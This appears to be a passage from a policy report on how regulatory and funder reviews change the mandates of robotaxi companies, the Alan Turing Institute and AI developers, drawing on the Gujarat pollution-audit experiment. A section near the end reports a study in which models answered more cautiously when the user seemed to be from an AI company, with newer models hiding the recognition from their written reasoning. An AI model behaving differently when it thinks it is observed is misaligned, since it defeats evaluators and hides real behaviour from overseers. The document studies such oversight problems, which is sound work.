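On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The DMV says it saw only the part up to the first stop and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had played the whole video. The DMV received a full copy on 13 October.

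On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC also suspended Cruise's driverless passenger service. Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers. Two days later it stopped driverless service in every other city.

Cruise already had its permits when it met the DMV, so an honest account of the dragging could only hurt it. As Figueroa and colleagues' model would suggest, the permit system gave Cruise a reason to be open while it was applying and a reason to keep quiet afterwards. The severe penalty for misleading the DMV was supposed to counteract this but failed to do so in October 2023.

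### Outside investigators and fines

Cruise hired two outside firms to investigate and published their findings in January 2024. Exponent, an engineering firm, found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which is why it pulled over instead of staying where it was.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with officials. It found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

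These investigations followed an incident and were not scheduled reviews. They came three months after the suspension, so they could not have caused it, but a frank account of what had gone wrong could have helped Cruise win its permits back.

In 2024, Cruise paid $112,500 in a settlement with the CPUC and $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted giving federal investigators a false report. The admission suggests more than a failure to communicate, although the false report was separate from the video.

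The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the billions General Motors had put into Cruise. The suspension did far more damage, because Cruise could not run a driverless service in its home state while Waymo continued to grow. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and the increasing competition.

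### Waymo's safety record

Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026).

Waymo supports its applications and public statements with comparisons between its cars and human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of these comparisons, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes another, based on insurance claims, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re.

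| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury; 55% lower rate of crashes reported to police |
| Insurance claims, 2024 | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections |
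| Waymo's estimate, August 2026 | More than 220 million | 94% fewer collisions that cause serious injury |

The insurance study is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on drivers or police to report a crash. Waymo's cars also had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars with modern safety features.

But the comparisons have limits. Waymo employees took part in the studies, and the figures for human drivers depend on assumptions about how many minor crashes go unreported. The 92% reduction in injury claims is based on only two claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Even Waymo's whole record of 220 million miles is too short for a firm comparison of deaths, because at the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in fewer than three over that distance.

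Raw totals can mislead in the other direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November. Waymo runs by far the largest robotaxi service in the state, so its share of crashes is almost no guide to how safe its cars are per mile. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found in its own analysis of federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling.

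Waymo has also paid for outside audits. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has audited its remote assistance programme, in which staff advise cars in confusing situations. The DMV's rules don't require such an audit or specify what a favourable result would allow the company to do.

### Nine months for eighteen counties

The DMV approved a much larger service area for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to a letter from Waymo to the CPUC. Waymo asked for the CPUC's approval in January 2026 and got it in August, almost nine months after the DMV's decision.

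Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026) reports that in May the CPUC asked how Waymo handles emergencies, because more than 60 of its cars had got stuck in traffic during a power cut in San Francisco the previous December. The CPUC also asked how Waymo stops children from travelling alone, which state rules forbid. A ride-hailing drivers' union had complained about this. Its members compete with Waymo, so it had its own reasons to object, but it raised a question that Waymo might not have raised itself.

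The delay cost Waymo money. The application also covered the Ojai, a new robotaxi model that began picking up passengers in June, and Waymo could not charge for Ojai rides until the CPUC decided. Waymo said it also wanted to see more progress in its trials before charging anyone. If the CPUC had never decided, Waymo would have kept its old service area and carried Ojai passengers for free, so it had a strong incentive to answer the questions.

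The approval covers 18 counties and allows Waymo to more than triple the area it serves around Los Angeles and San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) lists Sacramento and San Diego among the new areas. The approval is the clearest example of a safety review leading directly to a larger mandate, since Waymo could not legally have offered the same paid service without it.

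### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, its cars started driving past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May.

Waymo took its cars off freeways in May. In June it recalled 3,871 of them, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026). A robotaxi recall can consist of a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes: the cars sometimes failed to recognise construction zones, and sometimes drove into them because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

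The cars returned to freeways from 29 July, starting in Phoenix, after Waymo updated the software. On 5 November three of them drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. It found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo replied that its incidents in construction zones had caused no injuries or collisions.

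A car can crash less often than a human driver overall and still be dangerous to road workers. The comparisons by Kusano and colleagues would not have revealed this danger, because they count crashes and predate Waymo's public freeway service. The DMV's quarterly reports might have missed it too, since a car that drives through a construction zone without crashing or getting stuck may not register a failure. The new police notices could help to identify such cases.

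Waymo describes its withdrawal in May as voluntary. But CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The DMV will now lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo therefore needs the DMV's authorisation to resume freeway driving, which the DMV previously monitored.

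The DMV could ban freeway driving without closing Waymo's service on city streets, because a robotaxi's mandate can be divided by road, area and hour. The rules adopted in April explicitly let the DMV impose such restrictions. Officials may act sooner if they can remove part of a mandate instead of having to shut down the whole business. A general-purpose AI model's mandate is harder to divide, though a regulator could still restrict who may use the model or for what purposes.

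The ban also led Waymo to suspend freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) notes that the DMV has no authority in those cities.

### Reviews gave permission and incidents took it away

The big expansions, in 2022, 2023 and 2026, each followed a permit review. The contractions all followed incidents. Cruise halved its fleet after a collision with a fire engine and lost its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Waymo lost access to freeways after its cars drove into construction zones. There is no public evidence that a quarterly report, a renewal or an independent audit led to any of these restrictions.

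The reviews were still relevant to the contractions. The DMV could respond to the incident within days in November 2026 because Waymo was driving under a permit that the DMV could change. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no agency had a comparable permit to suspend, and OpenAI decided for itself how long to pause.

A company without permits cannot run driverless cars on California's public roads, so by the net-effect formula the reviews have greatly expanded Waymo's mandate, even with the freeway ban. They also expanded Cruise's for a little over two years, until the suspension stopped its driverless service. Even then, Cruise was legally no worse off than a company that had never applied for a driverless permit.

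The answer changes if California is compared with a state that requires less. Infobae notes that other states let robotaxi companies move from testing to public service with little supervision. Compared with those states, California delayed Waymo's expansion by months. The delay may have prevented accidents, but nobody knows how many because no study has compared the same cars under both sets of rules.

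## The Alan Turing Institute's five-year review by its funder

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, depends on a core grant from a public body, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). EPSRC can't order the institute to stop operating, as California's agencies can with a robotaxi company, but it can stop paying the grant. In 2023 it commissioned a five-year review of the institute to help decide how much to pay next, and on what terms.

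The institute does research and is not a frontier developer, and the reviewers focused far more on its performance and governance than on safety. The case therefore shows how a funder's scheduled review can change a mandate, but provides little evidence of how a safety finding would affect one.

### What the institute does and who pays for it

A group of universities set up the institute as a joint venture in 2015, and it added AI to its remit in 2017. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) describes some of its projects. With Britain's air traffic control service, it developed an AI system that can control a section of airspace in live trials. Its IceNet system forecasts Arctic sea ice six months ahead. Its researchers wrote guidance on AI ethics that a dozen government departments have used, and they work with the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies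 GCHQ and MI5.

None of this involves training frontier models. George Williamson, who now runs the institute, thinks Britain is unlikely to match the funding of the largest AI companies but could build smaller models for startups, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*, which summarises a *Guardian* interview. The institute does want to work on language models, and in October 2026 it advertised for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, at a salary of £96,000 to £115,000.

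At the time of the review, EPSRC's core grant was £15 million a year. It paid for the executives, rent, computers, lawyers and part of the research. The institute also raised money from companies, charities and government departments, but the reviewers thought these sources were unlikely to cover its running costs. EPSRC could therefore put the whole institute at risk by withdrawing its grant, even though the grant paid for only part of the institute's work.

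### How the five-year review worked

EPSRC belongs to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funding body, which reviews every institute it funds. The reviewers worked from May to December 2023. EPSRC asked them to assess the institute's purpose, research quality, leadership, value for money and plans for the next five years, and to recommend how much to invest in it. Responsible innovation was one of many other criteria.

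Nick Jennings, the vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel. Of its six other outside members, two came from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (DSTL), which is part of the Ministry of Defence, and one each came from the London School of Economics, Oxford Brookes University, the industry body UK Quantum and the Department for Transport.

The panel was independent of the institute's management, but not of everyone with an interest in the result. DSTL was one of the institute's partners. Kedar Pandya of EPSRC sat with the panel as an adviser, and he also received its advice and signed off the report for EPSRC. Another EPSRC official, Neil Viner, was on the institute's board. A funder's close involvement usually helps it know an institute well, but also makes it harder to review the institute without preconceptions.

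The panel read the institute's documents and interviewed at least 60 people, at least 35 of whom were institute staff, fellows, or members of its board and advisory groups. The others included university researchers, company representatives, civil servants and the heads of AI institutes in Norway and Spain. In September 2023, before it had finished its interviews, the panel gave its draft recommendations to the institute's chief executive and chair.

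UKRI's auditors checked the institute's governance and its use of grants in parallel. They gave "moderate assurance" on governance but only "limited assurance" on the use of grants, partly because staff had not filled in timesheets consistently, so the institute could not show that people had worked the hours it charged to UKRI projects. Because of this finding, UKRI decided that, until the institute fixed the problems, it would examine the institute's final spending statements more closely before making the last payment on each grant.

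### What the panel found

The panel admired much of the research and thought the institute had helped Britain's reputation in AI. The panel's main complaint was about governance. Every board member had a veto, which slowed decisions, and the founding universities still dominated the board although they no longer paid any core costs. Some researchers elsewhere thought the institute competed for grants and duplicated work universities could do themselves, though the panel also heard the opposite view.

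The panel also found it hard to work out how the institute had spent its core grant, but it partly blamed EPSRC. For a couple of years EPSRC had renewed the grant one year at a time, so the institute could not start a longer programme without taking a significant risk.

In March 2023, the institute had published a new strategy that promised to apply AI to three of society's "thorniest challenges": defence and national security, the environment, and healthcare (The Alan Turing Institute, 2023). The panel supported all three and did not rank them, but it had doubts about delivery because the institute had not explained what it would start, what it would stop or what results it expected.

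The panel advised EPSRC to attach four conditions to any further core funding:

| Condition | What the institute had to produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | A new constitution, agreed with EPSRC, that ends the founding universities' control | December 2024 |
| Strategy | A detailed account of the three challenges and their expected results | March 2024 |
| Implementation | Milestones, performance measures and a list of activities to drop or change | March 2024 |
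| Finance | A five-year plan for income and spending, with regular reporting | March 2024 |

EPSRC was to hold back new money until the institute had met these conditions or agreed a clear timeline for meeting them. Most of the reviews of AI companies lack a trigger like this, which makes new funding depend on authorisation. The timeline option makes the trigger much weaker, since the institute could get the money by making a credible promise.

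The panel also wanted EPSRC and the institute to agree rules on when the institute could compete for other UKRI grants. These rules would directly limit what the institute may do, in order to address the universities' complaint that it was a publicly funded rival.

None of the four conditions dealt with safety. The panel's most closely related finding was that the institute had no single process for checking the quality of the advice and technology it gave to others. The panel recommended creating one and building the institute's work on ethics into its research programmes, but did not make either a condition of the grant.

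### The next grant

The panel recommended five more years of core funding at £15 million a year or more. The institute got £100 million, or £20 million a year, and describes the award as "following the completion of our Quinquennial Review" (The Alan Turing Institute, 2024).

The review probably helped. The panel had finished its report in December 2023, a few months before the award, and had argued for both a long grant and some extra money. The institute had also acted on the most important condition by March 2024, nine months before the deadline, when its chief executive, Jean Innes, wrote that it had rewritten its constitution as EPSRC and the panel required. The panel had described the old arrangements as a barrier for the whole institute. The prospect of losing the grant may have prompted the institute to change them after years of complaints from other universities had failed to.

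But the government may have intended to pay anyway. Research Live (2024) reported that the £100 million was in the government's spring budget, which came before EPSRC published the panel's findings. Ministers had called the Turing the national institute for AI, and closing it when public interest in AI was intense would have been embarrassing. The panel's advice also can't explain the size of the award, because £15 million a year would have satisfied it.

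Without the review, EPSRC would most likely have given the institute another one-year grant, as it had been doing. Compared with that, the five-year award expanded what the institute could do, by letting it hire people and begin projects that take longer than a year. But the conditions also pushed it to work on fewer subjects, which shows that a funder can give an institute more money and a narrower mandate in the same decision.

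### The minister's demand in 2025

The five-year award was supposed to give the institute certainty. A little over a year later, the government wanted a different institute.

In July 2025 the science and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the institute asking it to turn towards defence, national security and "sovereign" capability, meaning AI that Britain itself controls. In September another minister, Lord Vallance, described the letter in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). He said the institute had made progress with its reforms but still needed to move from "a broad portfolio of projects" to a more focused model.

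The panel had also asked for focus, so Kyle was partly repeating its advice. But he also chose the subject to focus on, which the panel had not done. It had listed health and the environment alongside defence, and warned that defence partnerships could conflict with responsible innovation. It had also written that a national institute should be free of corporate and "other vested interests". A government department that wants particular research done arguably has such an interest, although the panel accepted that the institute should serve national priorities.

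The institute was in turmoil by then. Someone had made an anonymous whistleblowing complaint, which UKRI passed to the institute's own whistleblowing team without investigating it. Vallance explained in a second answer, also on Parallel Parliament, that the institute is independent and deals with complaints from its own staff. UKRI later received the institute's response to an independent review of the complaint. The institute's independence therefore let it handle accusations about itself, but it still could not ignore a minister's letter about its research.

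In October the institute launched a new programme after what Claridge's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025) called "a raft of resignations". The programme still covered health and the environment. Its defence work grew, with a mission to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyberattacks, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025). The institute also asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore, to advise its board on how it could best support the government's ambitions in defence and intelligence.

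This was a compromise, since the institute had moved in the direction Kyle wanted but kept all three challenges the panel had endorsed.

### The second review

In April 2026, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* announced the results of an independent midterm review. The reviewers again found excellent science, but judged the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They wanted a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". They also recommended clearer priorities, stronger governance, outside scientific advice, more stakeholders on the board, and a measure of value for money agreed with EPSRC.

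Several of these were old problems. Improvements to governance and financial reporting had both been conditions of the 2024 grant, and two years later the reviewers still wanted improvements in both. The institute may have formally met the conditions without changing enough in practice. The recommendation to *reinstate* scientific advice suggests that the institute's advisory arrangements had got worse since 2023, when that year's panel interviewed members of its outside advisory groups.

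The call for a single mission was new for a reviewer, though not for the government:

| | Panel, 2023 | Minister, 2025 | Midterm reviewers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Defence, environment and health, with no order of priority | Defence, national security and sovereign capability | One mission centred on resilience, security and defence |
| Number of projects | Fewer, with a list of what to stop | Fewer | Fewer, with clearer priorities |
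| Governance | End the founding universities' control | Further reform | Clearer decisions and more stakeholders on the board |

The evidence may have led the reviewers to the same view as Kyle, but their test made that result likely. They assessed whether the institute was doing what the country expected of it, and the government had announced its expectations nine months earlier. An institute that spent a third of its effort on hospitals would have done badly on "strategic alignment" however good the work was. The same institute had passed in 2023, when the national AI strategy was broader.

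Funders' reviews have a general weakness, because a funder can change what counts as success between reviews and the institute can then fail without having got any worse. Taxpayers provide the money, so it is fair to reply that elected ministers should have a say in its use. But the review is then partly a way of carrying out a political decision, and the reviewers don't deserve all the credit or blame for the change in mandate.

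### New management

The leadership changed during the same months. Innes left, and so did the chair, Doug Gurr, who went to run the Competition and Markets Authority for five years, as Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reported. Williamson took over as chief executive in May 2026. UKRI's announcement of its findings cannot have caused Innes's departure, because she left before it, and Gurr had another job to go to.

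UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan with measures of success, which outsiders would then assess. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress". This was probably the assessment UKRI had promised, although the article calls it a midterm review. Eight months is a short time to improve research, so the reviewers were presumably judging the institute's new plan and management more than its results.

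The new mission will narrow the institute's work less if security is defined broadly. In his October interview, Williamson said that Britain should not rely on foreign AI that another country could switch off, and he described climate problems as part of national security. The institute plans to work on weather forecasting, agriculture and detecting disinformation. If UKRI accepts such a broad definition, much of the environmental research that the panel endorsed in 2023 could continue as defence work.

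## How the design of a review affects its result

The Turing Institute did worse in its second review than in its first, but the second review used a different standard, so the two results are weak evidence of which kind of review works better. Facebook's switch from PwC to Protiviti has the same problem, because the order requiring the assessments changed along with the assessor. A fair comparison needs two kinds of review carried out at the same time on similar organisations. Economists have done this with polluting factories in India, but there is no comparable experiment on AI developers.

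### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's smoke and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. A factory may not use the same audit firm more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose their certificate.

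Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Presumably many auditors were skipping measurements and making up the results. The board didn't trust the reports and barely read them. Factory owners went to court to get the audits abolished, complaining that the board never followed up on them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative. They took 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities and chose about half at random for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

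1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
2. The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

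Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at factories under the old system, whose auditors didn't know that anyone might check their work. These percentages follow from the study's estimates for all pollutants:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

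The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, dust readings were especially inaccurate. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, when 59% did. They reported 73% of factories as just below the limit, which made the factories look legal but not suspiciously clean.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform did more than attract better auditors.

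About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories in the new system, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the electricity or water of about one factory in ten. The auditors couldn't close factories themselves, so their honesty probably mattered mainly because the board could act on their reports.

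Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the changes depended on one another. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract customers if factories could choose their auditors. They have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped by itself in the second year. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Its auditors placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

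### How much a pass is worth

A pass means little if nearly everyone gets one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how little. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that a developer is safe, and hires a reviewer who passes a share *p* of safe developers and a share *u* of unsafe ones. If the developer passes, the chance that it is safe becomes

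0.7 × *p* / (0.7 × *p* + 0.3 × *u*)

Here are two invented reviewers:

| | Lenient reviewer | Accurate reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Passes this share of safe developers | 95% | 90% |
| Passes this share of unsafe developers | 60% | 10% |
| Passes this share of all developers | 84.5% | 66% |
| Chance that a developer is safe after a pass | 79% | 95% |
| Chance that a developer is safe after a fail | 23% | 21% |

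A pass from the lenient reviewer raises the regulator's confidence that a developer is safe from 70% to only 79%, because that reviewer also passes most unsafe developers. A fail from either reviewer lowers that confidence by about the same amount, but the lenient reviewer fails less than half as many developers as the other does.

Gujarat's old dust audits were even less informative. Since 59% of factories broke the limit, a factory picked at random had a 41% chance of complying. Auditors passed 93% of factories. Even if they passed every compliant factory, a pass raised the chance of compliance from 41% to just 44% (0.41 / 0.93).

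Greater accuracy can expand or constrain mandates, depending on how sure the regulator wants to be that a developer is safe. Under a rule like Henry and colleagues' authorisation rule, a developer may expand only above a threshold. If the threshold is 90% confidence, a pass from the lenient reviewer is never enough, but the accurate reviewer's passes allow two-thirds of developers to expand. If the threshold is 75%, the lenient reviewer's passes allow 84.5% of developers to expand, and about a fifth of those are unsafe. The accurate reviewer would hold more developers back, including most of the unsafe ones.

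This assumes that the regulator knows how accurate its reviewers are. If it takes every pass at face value, a developer gains most by finding the most lenient reviewer available.

### More inspections or better-aimed ones

A regulator that has to use a lenient reviewer could order reviews more often. Five passes in a row from the lenient reviewer in the example would raise the 70% to about 96%, slightly higher than one pass from the accurate reviewer would. But this works only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated from one review to the next. A reviewer who misses a problem in the spring because the company doesn't mention it will probably miss it again in the autumn.

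*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second trial, which ran alongside the audit experiment. The trial doubled the rate at which the board's own inspectors visited a group of factories, with the extra visits spread at random. Compliance rose only slightly, though a regulator that counted inspections and citations would have called the programme a success. According to a version of the paper circulated in 2014, factories in the group were more than twice as likely to get an inspection and a citation for breaking the rules, but the board was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters.

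Duflo and colleagues found that when the board could choose which factories to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might get ten. They estimate from a model that the inspections the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The board achieved this despite poor information about which factories were polluting, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

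Scheduled AI reviews share some of the weakness of the random visits in the Gujarat trial, because reviewers go in whether or not there is much to find. The comparison is limited because Gujarat's board regulates about 20,000 factories and there are only a handful of frontier developers, so choosing which company to visit matters less than choosing what to examine once inside. The trial therefore supports letting reviewers follow their suspicions, as METR can at Anthropic, over giving each of them a set task, as OpenAI has done.

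The schedule is still worth keeping. If officials can choose whom to visit, a company can lobby to be left alone, and half of Gujarat's factories might go a year without an inspection. A regular review with a minimum scope, which officials can expand, avoids relying entirely on either their judgement or a fixed schedule.

### Familiar auditors

Multinational companies often pay for audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 such audits in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. It describes a factory in Pakistan that passed an audit a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

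An average audit reported 6.5 violations. Compared with other audits of the same factory, the number varied with the people doing the audit and with who paid:

- It was 4% lower if someone on the team had audited the factory before.
- It was 8% lower if the factory or its agent paid instead of the buyer.
- It rose by about one violation for every seven extra training courses that the best-trained member of the team had taken.
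- It was 6% to 7% higher if the team included a woman than if it was all male.
- It fell with each successive audit, and by the fourth it was nearly three violations lower than at the first.

The last result may have an innocent explanation, which is that factories fix what the auditors find. Auditors found slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

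Nobody re-checked these audits the way the engineers did in Gujarat, so a lower count could mean a better factory or a more lenient auditor. The result for returning auditors is still fairly convincing, because the firm picked its teams by language, availability and qualifications rather than by what they were likely to report. The result for payment is weaker, because factories sometimes ordered their own audits for a particular purpose, such as getting a certificate.

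Both effects are small next to the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat, perhaps partly because changing who pays does little by itself. METR takes no payment, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their reviewers. In Gujarat, the factory lost control over both the auditor's fee and the choice of auditor.

The reviewer's distance from the company is only one factor. A companion study by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when the monitoring seemed cooperative and when the auditors were highly trained, and especially when both were true. A reviewer who knows an AI developer well may therefore get more problems fixed, even if it reports slightly fewer.

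### What may not apply to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other industries. The biggest obstacle for AI is the lack of an agreed equivalent of a pollution meter. In Gujarat, engineers could check whether an auditor had told the truth by putting the same kind of instrument in the same chimney. If two teams assessed whether a model might secretly work against its developer, they could disagree completely, and neither could prove the other wrong.

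A model's behaviour can also depend on who seems to be testing it. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, that gave models the same tasks but varied who the user seemed to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes included a statement that they recognised the user. Newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot. An evaluator using a company laptop might therefore look like an employee to the model and get more cautious answers than the public does.

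Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample how models behave when there is no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, since a sample can test whether a model behaves normally when unobserved but can't show what a future model will do.

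Reviewers can still re-check many facts about a company without an instrument that measures how safe its models are. A second team could use records to establish whether a safety test took place before a release, who had access to a model's weights, or whether a filter was running. An unannounced check of the logs might have caught the lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters much sooner. The methods used in Gujarat are better suited to checking facts like these than to checking an overall estimate of catastrophic risk.

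Random assignment also needs enough reviewers to choose from. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the factories. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier AI developer. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. A lottery between three or four candidates would still take the choice away from the developer, but it could easily pick a reviewer with the wrong skills.

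### Proposals for auditing AI

Brundage and colleagues designed their January 2026 proposal specifically for AI. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them, and mostly draw conclusions about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI generally.
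- **Level 2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the whole organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** take even less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level.

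In the Bayes example, a higher level should reduce the share of unsafe developers that pass. Even at level 2, a company could still mislead its auditor, so a good result should not be fully reassuring.

To reach the higher levels, auditors would need access to a company's staff, training processes, records of computing use, and the internal workings of its models. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team would see it. An AI system might also summarise documents too secret for any outsider to read, though the auditors would then have to trust the system.

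Brundage and colleagues' proposals for auditor independence partly resemble the Gujarat reforms. They want standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an audit firm. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises financial auditors. This body could partly fill the role of Gujarat's engineers, although it would mostly be able to check the auditors' methods, not their conclusions.

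Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more work if AI companies adopted the plan. But these organisations also know from experience what access external reviewers lack.

The terms that METR proposed to developers in October 2026, as CNA reports them, each address a different weakness:

- Private interviews help reviewers find what the documents leave out. Chiodo considers access to people more important than access to files, since a pile of a million documents is as useless to an auditor as none.
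- Prompt publication makes a finding more likely to arrive while the company can still act on it.
- Openness about redactions and limits on access tells readers how much to trust the rest.

These terms would make reviews more accurate and easier to interpret. They don't cover who chooses the reviewer or what a developer must do after a bad finding.

Developers have reason to be careful about giving reviewers access. METR reported in August 2026 that it had been attacked twice that year. In one attack, the attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models already open to the public, and in the other they probed METR's systems. METR believes they didn't reach anything sensitive. As reviewers learn more secrets, they become more attractive targets, and a theft from a reviewer could be as damaging as one from the developer.

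### The case that reviews legitimise expansion

Some critics think better access would not solve the problem, because a review's main effect is to make a company look responsible. The accounting scholar Michael Power made the general argument in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. He argues that organisations learn to produce what auditors can easily check, and that the resulting audits reassure outsiders without necessarily improving the work. Short and colleagues cite him among those who question how independent and objective private monitors are.

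Others call it "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a weak audit makes a company look safer than it is. In this view, such a review expands the developer's mandate even if no law rewards passing it, because politicians see less need for rules and customers stop asking questions.

The blogger SE Gyges applied a similar argument to METR four days after Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is "not capable of being a meaningful check on Anthropic" because it lacks independence, staff, and any authority that Anthropic can't take back. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that presenting METR as a real check is suspicious enough to look like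 "an attempt to evade oversight".

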